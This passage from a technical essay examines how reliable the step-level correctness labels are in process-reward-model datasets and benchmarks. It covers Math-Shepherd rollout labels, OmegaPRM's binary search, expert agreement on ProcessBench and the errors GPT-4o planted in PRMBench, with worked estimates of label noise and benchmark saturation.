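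Sun and colleagues tried to correct for the difficulty of the problem. They divide the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate from the bare problem, and mark the step wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. To compute the success rates, they weight each rollout by the probability the model assigns it instead of counting all rollouts equally. If a wrong step cuts the success rate from 90% to 30%, eight rollouts would still give it a hard label of 1 about 94% of the time. Its ratio is one third, so Sun and colleagues would mark it wrong. If a correct step on a hard problem leaves the success rate unchanged at 20%, its ratio is 1 and it passes.

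To choose the cutoff, they ran rollouts from 1,000 human-labeled steps in PRM800K. Some steps that people had marked wrong still led to at least one right answer, so the "any success" rule would have accepted them. The ratio separated the human labels better, though not perfectly.

### Right answers reached by wrong steps

The polynomial problem shows a kind of error that no number of rollouts can catch. Suppose a solution claims that the fourth root, r, must be 0. This is false, because the problem doesn't determine r. But p(0) = 6r and p(4) = 24 − 6r, so their sum is 24 whatever r is. Every rollout that accepts the false claim and does the arithmetic correctly ends in 24, so the step gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label close to 1. The ratio used by Sun and colleagues would not help either, since the false claim makes the problem easier.

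Wrong steps are especially likely to be labeled correct when the original solution ends in the right answer, because the rest of that solution is already one successful continuation from the wrong step. LLemma-7B, which sampled the continuations, is similar in size to the models that wrote the solutions and was trained on similar problems, so it will often reach the right answer where they did.

The effect can be large. If 90% of wrong steps had a 1% recovery rate and the other 10% had a 40% recovery rate, the program would label about 17% of all wrong steps correct using eight rollouts. But the wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer would mostly be those with the 40% recovery rate. The program would label about 82% of the wrong steps in those solutions correct, assuming that the completer recovers as often as the model that wrote the solution. The final step of such a solution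 automatically gets a 1, because there is nothing left to complete and the answer matches.

How much this matters depends on how many solutions in the dataset reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. In the ProcessBench annotations, such solutions were rare for grade-school problems and common for olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues had people check correct-answer solutions from a newer model and also found that flawed reasoning became more common as problems got harder. MATH problems are between grade-school and olympiad problems in difficulty, so the 270,000 MATH solutions probably have more of these errors than the GSM8K ones.

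Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect, causing correct steps to be labeled wrong. If the reference answer is wrong, a good completer starting from a correct step will fail to match it, and the program will probably mark the solution wrong from the first step on. If Lightman's offhand guess that 6% of GSM8K answers are wrong is roughly right, this could affect thousands of solutions.

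### Potential or correctness

Math-Shepherd deliberately measures a step's potential. It argues that reasoning aims to reach a well-founded result, so a step that can lead to one is good. The paper accepts that this definition adds noise, but points out that outcome labels are noisy too and still train useful reward models. The method needs no expert labelers, and although rollouts take a lot of computing, the paper says they cost far less than human annotation.

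Math-Shepherd's best evidence is a best-of-N test on MATH. With up to 256 solutions per problem sampled from LLaMA2-70B, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels picked better solutions than one trained on PRM800K. The paper gives two reasons. The first is that PRM800K labels solutions written by GPT-4, whereas Math-Shepherd labels solutions from open models like the one in the test. The second is that Math-Shepherd's dataset is four times as large, which is roughly correct, since it has 440,000 solutions and Lightman and colleagues collected about 100,000 for PRM800K.

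Neither reason concerns label accuracy, so Math-Shepherd could have scored higher on this test even with less accurate labels. The match between training data and tested model seems to matter. When Luo and colleagues used PRMs to weight votes among 64 solutions to each of 500 problems, Math-Shepherd was 0.2 points (one problem) ahead of PRM800K with one Google model and 0.4 points (two problems) behind with another.

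Best-of-N also counts only final answers, so it favors a model that has learned to predict whether the final answer will be correct. This fits Zhang and colleagues' objection that rollout labels train a value model instead of a PRM.

A test of how to combine step scores supports the view that PRMs trained on rollout labels predict whether a solution will succeed rather than whether each step is correct. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, it makes sense to multiply the scores or take the lowest. If each score predicts whether the whole solution will succeed, multiplying them counts the same event many times, and the last score should be the best guide. The last score worked better than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on rollout labels, but worse for PRMs trained on labels from people or an LLM judge.

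In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) make a serious case that step rewards should help a model find right answers, and that mathematical correctness may be the wrong target. A model exploring a hard problem might need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the answer. They reward *progress*, the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it, rather than the success rate itself.

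In one example, a search program compares a step that lowers the success rate by 5 points from a promising position with a step that raises it by 20 points from a worse one. If the program ranks steps only by the success rate after each one, it keeps the harmful step, because that rate also reflects the good steps before it. Searching with progress-based rewards was over 8% more accurate than ranking complete solutions with an outcome reward model, and reinforcement learning with these rewards needed about a sixth as much data.

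Setlur and colleagues also show that a stronger completer isn't always better. If it can solve the problem from any position, its success rate is about the same after a good step as after a bad one, so the rollouts provide little information about the step. Math-Shepherd had conjectured that stronger models would improve the labels further. A stronger completer raises p in the two formulas, which helps, but it also raises q.

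Estimating the chance of success is reasonable for guiding a search, though estimating progress is probably better. Labels used to find mistakes in a solution should instead mark whether each step is wrong. Math-Shepherd's hard labels suit neither use well, because they reduce the success rate to a yes or no at a very low cutoff. A step that cuts the success rate from 90% to 30% would usually get the same label as a perfect step.

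### OmegaPRM and faster searching

Running rollouts from every step takes a lot of compute, and most datasets need only the position of the first error. OmegaPRM, a method from Luo and colleagues, therefore looks for that error by binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and runs rollouts from the midpoint. If any reach the correct answer, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. With k rollouts per check and M steps, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM, so a 16-step solution takes about four checks instead of 16.

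In the paper's example, a quarter of the rollouts from step 4 succeed, so the error must come later. Half of the rollouts from step 6 succeed and none from step 7 do, so the method marks step 7 as the error.

The reasoning holds only if the checks produce no false positives or negatives, and one bad check can cause more labeling errors here than in Math-Shepherd. In a 16-step solution whose first error is in step 5, the search starts at step 8. If a rollout from there still reaches the correct answer, the search moves on to steps 9 to 16 and never returns to step 5. It then places the first error too late and labels every wrong step before that point as correct.

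Luo and colleagues knew about both kinds of error and tried to limit them by filtering the problems. They ran 32 rollouts on each of 12,000 MATH training problems and dropped those that the model always or never solved. But a problem that the model solved only once in 32 tries stayed in. If the success rate is still 1 in 32 after a correct first step, there is a 78% chance that eight rollouts from that step will all fail.

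OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and searches them for further errors, preferring rollouts that went wrong from a position where the model usually succeeds. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labeled examples, compared with 200,000 for the step-by-step method. Much of this 75-fold gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts, since binary search alone can't explain it. Many of the examples therefore share their opening steps, so together they provide less information than 15 million independent ones would. Luo and colleagues trained on a random 1.5 million of them.

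*MM-PRM* (2025) describes tree search of this kind as the most effective way to produce step labels at scale. The search reduces the computation needed per label, but each check still depends on whether a completer happens to reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still starts from Math-Shepherd's hard and soft formulas.

Luo and colleagues also criticized how Math-Shepherd splits solutions into steps. They observed that the usual approach, a simple rule such as starting a new step at every line break, produces many steps that lack coherence, though they gave no count. They guessed that a PRM doesn't need meaningful steps, so they cut solutions into pieces of roughly equal length, about 16 pieces for an average solution, rather than trying to find better boundaries.

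Rollouts work even when a step ends in the middle of an equation, because a completer can continue from any point. The labels on such steps are hard to check by hand, since half an equation is neither correct nor wrong. An auditor would have to judge the whole solution up to that point, or skip the fragment and report how many such steps the sample contained.

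## ProcessBench: several experts per solution until three agree

A solution entered ProcessBench only after three people with doctoral-level mathematics had given it the same first-error label. ProcessBench's labels are therefore better checked than those in PRM800K or Math-Shepherd, but I know of no independent re-annotation, so the number of wrong labels is unknown. The experts often disagreed. On the hardest solutions that contain an error, a single expert matched the final label only about 78% of the time. The best models now match the labels roughly as often as a single expert did, and it is unclear how many of their disagreements with the labels are due to label errors.

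### How the team built it

Zheng and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, needed complete solutions to test models on, but PRM800K's test data had only 90 suitable ones. The phase 2 solutions in that data stop at the first wrong step, so a model could find the error by picking the last step.

The team took problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, generated the solutions. The team did not use the four weakest models for the olympiad-level sets, and a code bug left the MATH set without solutions from two of the largest.

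Models split their solutions into paragraphs inconsistently, so the team removed all line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones at logical boundaries. This reduced one solution, which finds the focus of an ellipse, from eleven paragraphs to four. Two of the original eleven contained only an equation. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the team removed any whose final answer had changed. Longer steps also make it easier for people to agree on where an error is, because there are fewer steps to choose from.

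Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also compared each final answer with the reference answer. The team used the results to balance the sample at 200 right and 200 wrong answers for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three sets. The team also avoided taking too many solutions from the weakest or strongest models.

The annotators had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial, but they told the team that they still hesitated over competition problems they weren't sure how to solve, which made their work slower and less accurate. The team therefore gave them the reference solutions and told them to still check the model's solution step by step. OpenAI had withheld reference solutions from the PRM800K labelers to avoid bias. A valid but unusual approach may look wrong next to a reference solution, and three experts who read the same one could all make the same mistake.

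Three experts labeled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same label. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. As a result, the overall discard rate was about 30%, or roughly 1,450 solutions, leaving 3,400.

The team also dropped solutions whose final answer was marked wrong but in which the experts found no error. These made up less than 1% and came mostly from the olympiad-level sets. Either the experts had overlooked a mistake, the reference answer was wrong, or the model checking the answers had failed to recognize an equivalent one. Dropping these solutions was sensible, but it doesn't catch every wrong reference answer. If experts trusted a wrong reference answer and marked a correct step as the error, the solution stayed in the benchmark with that wrong label.

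### How often the experts agreed

Zheng and colleagues report how many experts it took to get three matching labels. The percentages cover only the solutions they kept:

| Problems | Final label | Solutions | First three agreed | Fourth needed | Fifth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | error | 207 | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| GSM8K | no error | 193 | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| MATH | error | 594 | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% |
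| MATH | no error | 406 | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | error | 661 | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| OlympiadBench | no error | 339 | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | error | 759 | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Omni-MATH | no error | 241 | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |

Experts agreed much more easily that a solution had no error than on where an error was. This is partly because "no error" is a single answer, while typically five to nine steps could be the first wrong one.

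The erroneous Omni-MATH solutions had the lowest agreement. Suppose each expert independently gives the right label with probability p, which is the same for every solution. All three are then right with probability p³. The first three experts agreed on 47.8% of these solutions, so p³ can be at most 0.478, and

p ≤ 0.478^(1/3) ≈ 0.78.

The assumptions are unrealistic, but relaxing them mostly lowers the estimate. If some solutions are harder than others, or if experts tend to be right about the same ones, three experts will agree more often for a given average accuracy. The 47.8% also includes cases where all three agreed on a wrong label. The true average could be above 78% only if experts' mistakes fell on different solutions more often than chance would predict, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

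We can also count the matching votes directly, without assuming independence. When a fourth expert settled the label, two of the first three had already given it. When a fifth did, two of the first four had. An expert from the initial group therefore matched the final label, on average, in

0.478 + 0.256 × 2/3 + 0.266 × 1/2 ≈ 0.78

of these solutions. The same calculation gives 80% for erroneous solutions on OlympiadBench, 84% on MATH and 87% on GSM8K. For error-free solutions it gives between 92% and 99%.

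These numbers overstate the experts' accuracy because they exclude the discarded solutions, where at most two of five experts can have been right. Zheng and colleagues don't report the discard rate by difficulty. If they discarded 30% of the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions, a single expert would have been right at most 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 67% of the time.

The 84% for MATH is probably the best available hint about PRM800K, which also uses MATH problems. It suggests that one qualified person working alone would misplace the first error in about one in six erroneous solutions. PRM800K labelers may have done worse, since they had no reference solution and mostly saw wrong solutions chosen to be convincing.

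### How wrong labels could survive

Requiring three matching votes removes most mistakes that experts make at random, but not mistakes that several of them share. Suppose each expert is right 65% of the time. If the most common wrong label gets 10% of the votes and the other wrong votes are scattered, about 1% of the retained labels will be wrong. If it gets 20%, about 7% will be. These vote shares are hypothetical, and the published figures don't show how often experts chose the same wrong label.

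When three experts agree on a wrong label, that label is probably often "no error". Experts who raise false alarms may each pick a different step, but everyone who misses a solution's only mistake gives the same label. The team dropped solutions labeled error-free if their final answers were wrong, so these missed errors can remain only in solutions with right answers. An auditor with limited time should probably start with the 1,179 solutions labeled error-free, especially the 241 from Omni-MATH.

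Zheng and colleagues themselves warn that some error locations may be inaccurate, particularly for olympiad-level problems.

### The missing 30%

Discarding disputed solutions makes the benchmark cleaner, because a label that only two of five experts support would often be wrong. But it also makes the benchmark easier than the original set of solutions, because those with hard-to-find errors are discarded more often. If each expert has a 90% chance of finding the first error and those who miss it rarely agree on another answer, a solution has a 99% chance of being kept. If each expert's chance is 50%, the solution's chance is also 50%.

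The agreement figures suggest that many solutions were of the second kind. If all erroneous Omni-MATH solutions had been equally hard to judge, and the first three experts had settled 47.8% of the retained ones, a fourth should have settled about 35% and a fifth about 17%, but each settled about 26%. This pattern fits a mixture of solutions with fairly obvious errors and solutions that experts found very hard to judge, and the team must have discarded many more of the hard ones.

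A model's score on ProcessBench will therefore tend to overstate how well it finds errors in a random sample of solutions from the same generators. The score also can't show whether a model is better than the experts at judging the solutions they couldn't agree on, which is where a good automatic checker would be most useful. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the bias but point out that these solutions may have been beyond their annotators' abilities. Keeping them would have required better annotators or a "disputed" label.

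### Right answers with a wrong step

The experts found an error in many solutions whose final answer was right:

| Problems | Right-answer solutions | With a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

No generator stood out as much worse than the others, and the rate was higher on harder problems for all of them.

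The 18.8% for MATH is relevant to Math-Shepherd because its program tends to accept wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. If Math-Shepherd's MATH solutions resemble those in ProcessBench, nearly one in five of those with right answers contains a wrong step. The comparison is rough because Math-Shepherd used earlier models, and its problems came from the training set instead of the test set.

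Annotators found errors in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, but some of those errors may be missing justifications rather than false statements. A model can reach the right answer to an olympiad problem by checking a few small cases and assuming that the pattern continues. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask annotators to record the type of error, so the published labels don't distinguish missing justifications from incorrect algebra.

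Discarding solutions probably lowered the reported rates, because experts agreed less often on solutions with errors and the team therefore likely discarded a larger share of them. Any errors the experts missed would also make the true rates higher than reported. However, annotators had a reference solution and may have been too strict about steps that the model's solution skipped. The generators date from 2024 or earlier, so these results don't give a rate for current models.

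### Scores in 2026

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored highest in the original evaluation, with an average ProcessBench F1 of 87.9 across the four sets. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 71.5, and GPT-4o scored 61.9.

In October 2026 Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reported scores of 84.9 for Claude Sonnet 5, 84.7 for Claude Fable 5.1, 84.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 79.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. All four scored lower than o1-mini, although they are far better at mathematics. The prompt may partly explain this. Zheng and colleagues asked only for the position of the first error, whereas Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step, using instructions written for proofs. The second prompt could make a model stricter about missing justifications.

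Another possible explanation is that there is little room left above the high 80s. We can estimate what one of the annotators would have scored by applying the matching-vote calculation to solutions with and without errors and combining the results into an F1:

| Problems | One expert (estimated F1) | o1-mini (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.4 | 93.2 |
| MATH | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 86.7 | 87.2 |
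| Omni-MATH | 84.7 | 82.4 |
| Average | 88.4 | 87.9 |

The two columns are very close. The comparison favors the expert, who had a reference solution and whose own vote helped decide the final label. An equally skilled outsider would probably score lower than 88.4. A score in the high 80s is therefore about as good as a qualified person's, though a model might still score 95, since three votes are more reliable than one.

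ProcessBench also no longer separates small models from large ones very well. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on PRM800K, and it scored 83.0 on ProcessBench, within two points of the best commercial model they tested. On Hard2Verify, the small model scored 63.1, while the commercial models scored between 81.0 and 86.0. The small model had probably learned to find ordinary errors and to place them where human labelers do, which helps more on ProcessBench than on harder material.

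Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) left ProcessBench out of their evaluation in *Reasoning Jury* because its solutions are much shorter than the reasoning they wanted to judge.

### Model mistakes or label mistakes?

Most of the remaining disagreements are about where the error is. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, scored models on ProcessBench in three ways: by whether they named the exact step, by whether they came within one step of it, and by whether they were right that the solution contained an error at all. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, with a majority vote over eight attempts, scored 84.7%, 90.4% and 96.2%. So it missed the exact label on 15.3% of solutions, which break down as follows:

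- On 5.7%, it was one step away.
- On 5.8%, it agreed that there was an error but placed it further away.
- On 3.8%, it disagreed about whether there was an error.

Wu and colleagues call the benchmark saturated because of the high scores for detecting whether a solution contains an error. A program that labeled every wrong-answer solution erroneous and every right-answer solution error-free would be right 84.7% of the time on this task, so 96.2% is a real improvement but a smaller one than it sounds. They attribute the high scores to the solutions coming from older models, which made more elementary errors than newer reasoning models do.

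Giving gpt-oss-120b the standard answers lowered its exact score slightly, to 83.3%. This suggests that not knowing the answer was not the main cause of its misses.

People also agree much less often on where the first error is than on whether there is one. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators marked the first false claim in model-written reasoning. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step and 64.3% of the time to within one step. The pilot covered only 18 pieces of reasoning. ProcessBench's labels should be more consistent, because it filtered out the solutions with the worst disagreements, but some ambiguity must remain. If a solution assumes in step 2 that a function is linear and derives a false claim from that in step 5, one careful reader may choose step 2 because the assumption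 is unjustified, while another chooses step 5 because it contains the first false statement.

With weaker models, many disagreements with the labels are clearly model errors. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench. In one, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the model repeated the steps without recalculating and accepted them. In another, the model rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area because of how the solution had read a diagram. Shifting the model's internal activations in a direction associated with rejecting steps made it find the arithmetic error, and shifting them in the opposite direction fixed the other case. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their method, so they don't show how often such errors occur, and an 8-billion-parameter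 model will make more simple mistakes than the leading models.

For the best models, label errors and differences in labeling rules probably account for a larger share of the misses, because these models make fewer mistakes of their own. But there is no published count. To get one, experts would have to read the disputed solutions without knowing which label came from the benchmark and which from the model. A good place to start would be the 3.8% of cases where gpt-oss-120b's label differed from the benchmark's on whether the solution contained an error at all. There are only about 130 of these, and differences over an error's exact location matter less in them.

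Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, offer a way to choose what else to check. They collected answers from 114 models on seven other benchmarks and modeled the probability that a model matches the recorded label as

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The value c is the match rate for very weak models, and d is the rate for arbitrarily strong ones. On a hard item with a correct label, stronger models match the label more often. If the label is wrong, they often match it *less*. Land and Bikel therefore fit each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flag it if the second version fits better.

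Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% were mislabeled. That figure relies on GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models, so it may miss errors those models share. Counting disagreements among the ten best models worked almost as well, at 91.5%. Land and Bikel also found mistakes from GSM8K that later benchmarks had copied unchanged. ProcessBench takes its problems and reference solutions from GSM8K and three other existing datasets, so it could have inherited similar mistakes.

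Applying the method to ProcessBench would require only the predictions of many models on each solution, but interpreting the results would take more human judgment than for multiple-choice questions. If strong models all flag an unjustified step before the labeled error, the experts may have missed an error, or the models may be applying a stricter standard of justification than the benchmark's rules require.

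## PRMBench: planting errors in solutions believed correct

ProcessBench needed at least three experts per solution because nobody knew in advance where the errors were. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, avoided this search by planting the errors. They took PRM800K solutions that people had labeled fully correct, had GPT-4o insert errors of a chosen type, and used GPT-4o's list of the wrong steps as the labels. This is cheap and gives plenty of examples of each error type. But volunteers reviewed only a tenth of the results, and their instructions didn't ask them to check the step labels. Some published examples have labels that look wrong.

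### How GPT-4o planted the errors

PRMBench has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 step labels. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are labeled wrong. The researchers gave GPT-4o a problem, its answer, a correct solution and a description of one error type. GPT-4o returned an edited solution, a short explanation, and separate lists of step numbers for the steps it had modified and the steps that were now wrong. It could also add steps or change the problem. The researchers filtered out responses that broke the required format.

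| Group | Category | Planted flaw | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | a step the solution doesn't need | 758 |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | reasoning that loops back to an earlier step | 758 |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | a statement that contradicts known facts | 757 |
| Soundness | Step consistency | a step that contradicts another step | 758 |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | a rule that holds elsewhere but not here | 757 |
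| Soundness | Confidence invariance | a false statement made with great certainty | 757 |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | a missing condition or assumption | 756 |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | a subtly altered statement that still looks right | 750 |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | none (a different correct solution) | 165 |

Four of these are easier to understand from the paper's examples:

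- **Redundancy.** A scoop of gelato costs 1,200 lire or $1.50, and the task is to convert 1,000,000 lire to dollars. The edited solution divides 1.50 by 1,200 and then does the same division again.
- **Circular reasoning.** Given x² − x − 1 = 0, the task is to find x³ − 2x + 1. The edited solution assumes that the value is 2, substitutes, and concludes that it is 2.
- **Missing prerequisite.** The edited solution replaces (√(x − 3))² = 5 with |x − 3| = 5. It ignores the condition that x can't be below 3, so it accepts x = −2 as well as x = 8.
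- **Deceptive step.** By the mean value theorem, a smooth function's slope equals its average slope somewhere in any interval. The edited solution claims that three functions must all do this at the same point, but each may do it at a different one.

A model under test labels every step, and its *PRMScore* is the average of two F1 scores:

PRMScore = ½ · F1(wrong steps) + ½ · F1(correct steps)

Each F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, whereas ProcessBench F1 combines two accuracies. Song and colleagues' formula does not specify the weights, but their results match equal weights. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark built in a similar way, gives the formula with equal weights.

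About 84% of PRMBench steps are labeled correct. Under the benchmark's own scoring formula, a program that approved every step would therefore score about 46, and one that guessed at random would score about 43. The lowest model score in the main results is 47.0, so every model there does better than random guessing, although Song and colleagues list random guessing at 50 and write that some models do worse.

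### What the volunteers checked

Five volunteers, each with a bachelor's degree or equivalent, reviewed 10% of the data, or about 620 solutions. They answered two yes-or-no questions about each one:

- Is the edited solution reasonable? A "yes" meant both that someone could plausibly have written it and that it was definitely wrong in the way the error type describes.
- Does it differ from the original, either in its logic or in what it states?

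Over 92% of the reviewed solutions passed the reasonableness question, and over 98% passed the difference question. If the sample was random, up to about 450 of the unreviewed solutions would fail the reasonableness question. Not all of these would have bad labels, because a volunteer could also answer "no" to a solution that contained the intended error but that nobody would write.

Volunteers could also approve a solution with bad labels. If an edited solution contains an obvious error in step 8, a volunteer could approve it even though GPT-4o listed step 9 instead, or missed two later steps that the error made wrong. The questions didn't ask whether the original solution was correct. Song and colleagues don't report how often volunteers agreed with one another.

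PRMBench also measured human performance, which gives a rough idea of how reliable the step labels are. Three volunteers with similar qualifications judged 450 solutions and scored 83.8. Someone who matched 90% of the labels on both correct and wrong steps would score about the same, and would disagree with more than one label per solution on average. We don't know how many of the disagreements were the volunteers' mistakes and how many were GPT-4o's.

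### How wrong labels get in

If a PRM800K labeler missed an error in the starting solution, PRMBench labels that step correct, and a model that flags the error loses points. The share of starting solutions with such errors is unknown because PRM800K has no measured error rate.

The two datasets also treat unneeded steps differently. A PRM800K labeler could accept them, but they count as errors in some parts of PRMBench. In the circular-reasoning example, the original solution works out x with the quadratic formula but never uses the result. The edited version keeps those steps, and GPT-4o's explanation criticizes only the circular ones.

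The edit may also leave a step correct. One problem asks for the product (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8), which is 1/8. The solution correctly reduces this to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8), then takes a planted detour through the formula for the *sum* of two sines. PRMBench labels all eight steps from 8 to 15 as wrong, but at least four of them are correct. Step 9 states the formula correctly, steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly, and step 14 contains the true statement that the formula doesn't help. The first false equation is in step 12, which replaces sin(π/4) with 1.

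A rule against useless steps could justify these labels, but Song and colleagues describe the planted steps as counterfactual, which they define as contradicting the truth. They use this example to show how models fail, since a Gemini reasoning model gave the formula in step 9 the highest possible validity score and the benchmark counts that as a mistake.

Finally, an edit can make a step wrong without changing it. In the square-root example, GPT-4o changed the problem, which originally asked for the solutions of |x − 3| = 5. The last line still gives 8 and −2, which is right for the original problem but wrong for the new one. GPT-4o's explanation mentions this, but its instructions required every step it listed as wrong to be listed as modified too, which would exclude an unchanged line like this one.

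The prompt that Song and colleagues used for redundancy errors contains the opposite mistake. It includes the gelato problem as a worked example, with steps 4, 7 and 8 listed as wrong. Steps 4 and 7 repeat earlier calculations, but step 8 is just "That's the final answer", unchanged from the original solution. GPT-4o may have copied this kind of mistake into other redundancy items.

*MedPRMBench* had a much stricter check. A program compared the original and edited texts to correct the list of wrong steps, and 86 physicians reviewed the nearly 15,000 candidate items. For 1,000 of these, another physician labeled the steps independently. The labels agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. The review also raised the share of wrong steps found by a model trained on the data by 6.55 percentage points, and cut its rate of false alarms on correct solutions from 5.6% to 2.1%.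 Medical reasoning leaves more room for judgment than algebra, so a similar review of PRMBench might change less.

### Do models trained on public data favor "correct"?

Song and colleagues conclude that PRMs often favor the label "correct". Several of them do, including ReasonEval-7B, whose training data came from PRM800K. But Llemma-PRM800k-7B, trained on the same dataset, does not, and neither does Math-Shepherd-7B. The "all steps accepted" column is calculated from the two before it:

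| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | All steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 51.5% | 61.1% | 50% | 47.0 |
| Llemma-PRM800k-7B | 66.4% | 48.5% | 64% | 52.0 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 94% | 54.2 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 93% | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.6% | 91% | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 58.2% | 76% | 66.8 |

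A model with no overall bias toward accepting or rejecting steps would accept about 84% of them. Math-Shepherd-7B accepts only half, possibly because its training labels reflect the chance of reaching the right answer, which can be low even after a correct step. A lower cutoff for turning scores into labels would also make the same model accept more steps. At least one row of the published results is unreliable, because Skywork-PRM-7B is listed as accepting 30.1% of correct steps in one table and 88.5% in another.

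Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, attribute the tendency to accept wrong steps partly to training data such as PRM800K, in which most steps are correct. ReasonEval-7B fits this explanation, but Llemma-PRM800k-7B and GenPRM-7B don't. In the paper's results, GenPRM-7B accepts 52% of correct steps and rejects 74% of wrong ones.

Agrawal and colleagues then trained a PRM to rank correct steps above wrong ones. It accepted 47.1% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, compared with 69.3% for the baseline. They built their training pairs from PRM800K, so the model may have seen some of PRMBench's original solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes every model trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison because of this overlap.

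### Planted errors compared with natural ones

Planting errors allows a benchmark to include enough of each type to compare them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, for example, rejected 43.3% of the wrong steps in the empirical-soundness items but only 3.5% of the redundant steps. A collection of natural errors might have too few redundant steps to show this difference. The low rejection rate for redundant steps isn't necessarily a weakness, since a model trained to judge correctness should accept a true but unneeded step.

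Planting errors also lets researchers measure what reviewers miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compared human and model reviewers on code with inserted bugs, and the models caught many more. With natural bugs, nobody would know how many both groups had missed. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) also planted errors because natural ones are hard to control, but manually verified that each edited solution contained exactly one intended error.

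The main objection is that planted errors can differ from the mistakes models make. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, warns that planted errors may reflect how they were made, so good performance on them may not carry over to natural ones. PRMBench has some glaring examples. One planted step begins "Incorrectly substitute", and the cosine solution ends with a remark that "the mistake" didn't change the answer. A model could flag these solutions without checking any mathematics.

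The errors may also lack variety, because GPT-4o wrote all of them. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that errors written by language models cluster more tightly than real human errors, and that LLM judges do worse on the human ones. That comparison doesn't show whether planted errors are less varied than the errors a model makes when solving problems itself.

Planted errors may have limited value for training even when they closely resemble natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 solutions in which a model had made a multiplication mistake and generated 10,000 planted alternatives for each mistake. Nearly all the natural mistakes appeared among the planted ones, but training on planted errors didn't teach models to correct themselves.

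There is some evidence of transfer from planted errors to natural ones, too. A PRM trained only on the planted medical errors in *MedPRMBench* beat six of nine math-trained PRMs on ProcessBench, where the errors are natural.

PRMScore is a weak predictor of how well a PRM picks solutions. Song and colleagues compared it with best-of-8 accuracy using Somers' D, a measure of rank agreement that runs from −1 to 1. Somers' D was −0.05 for seven PRMs on two datasets and 0.28 for thirteen PRMs on four. However, the thirteen PRMs had average accuracies between 82.6% and 84.4%, so small random differences could have changed their order.

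I would trust ProcessBench more to measure how well a PRM finds errors in real solutions. PRMBench is more useful for learning which kinds of flaw a PRM misses, preferably after someone has checked the labels for that category.

### PRMBench-V

*Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning* (Chan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to science and math problems with images. Its benchmark, PRMBench-V, has 8,163 test cases because GPT-4o planted each of nine error types in the solution to each of 907 queries. Differences between error types therefore can't come from differences between the problems. Misreading the image replaces multi-solution consistency as the ninth type.

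GPT-4o also wrote the starting solutions. To check them, the researchers removed the last step of each solution and had three models, including GPT-4o, finish it. They kept the solution only if all three reached the right answer. Like Math-Shepherd's rollouts, this check can miss wrong steps that still lead to right answers.

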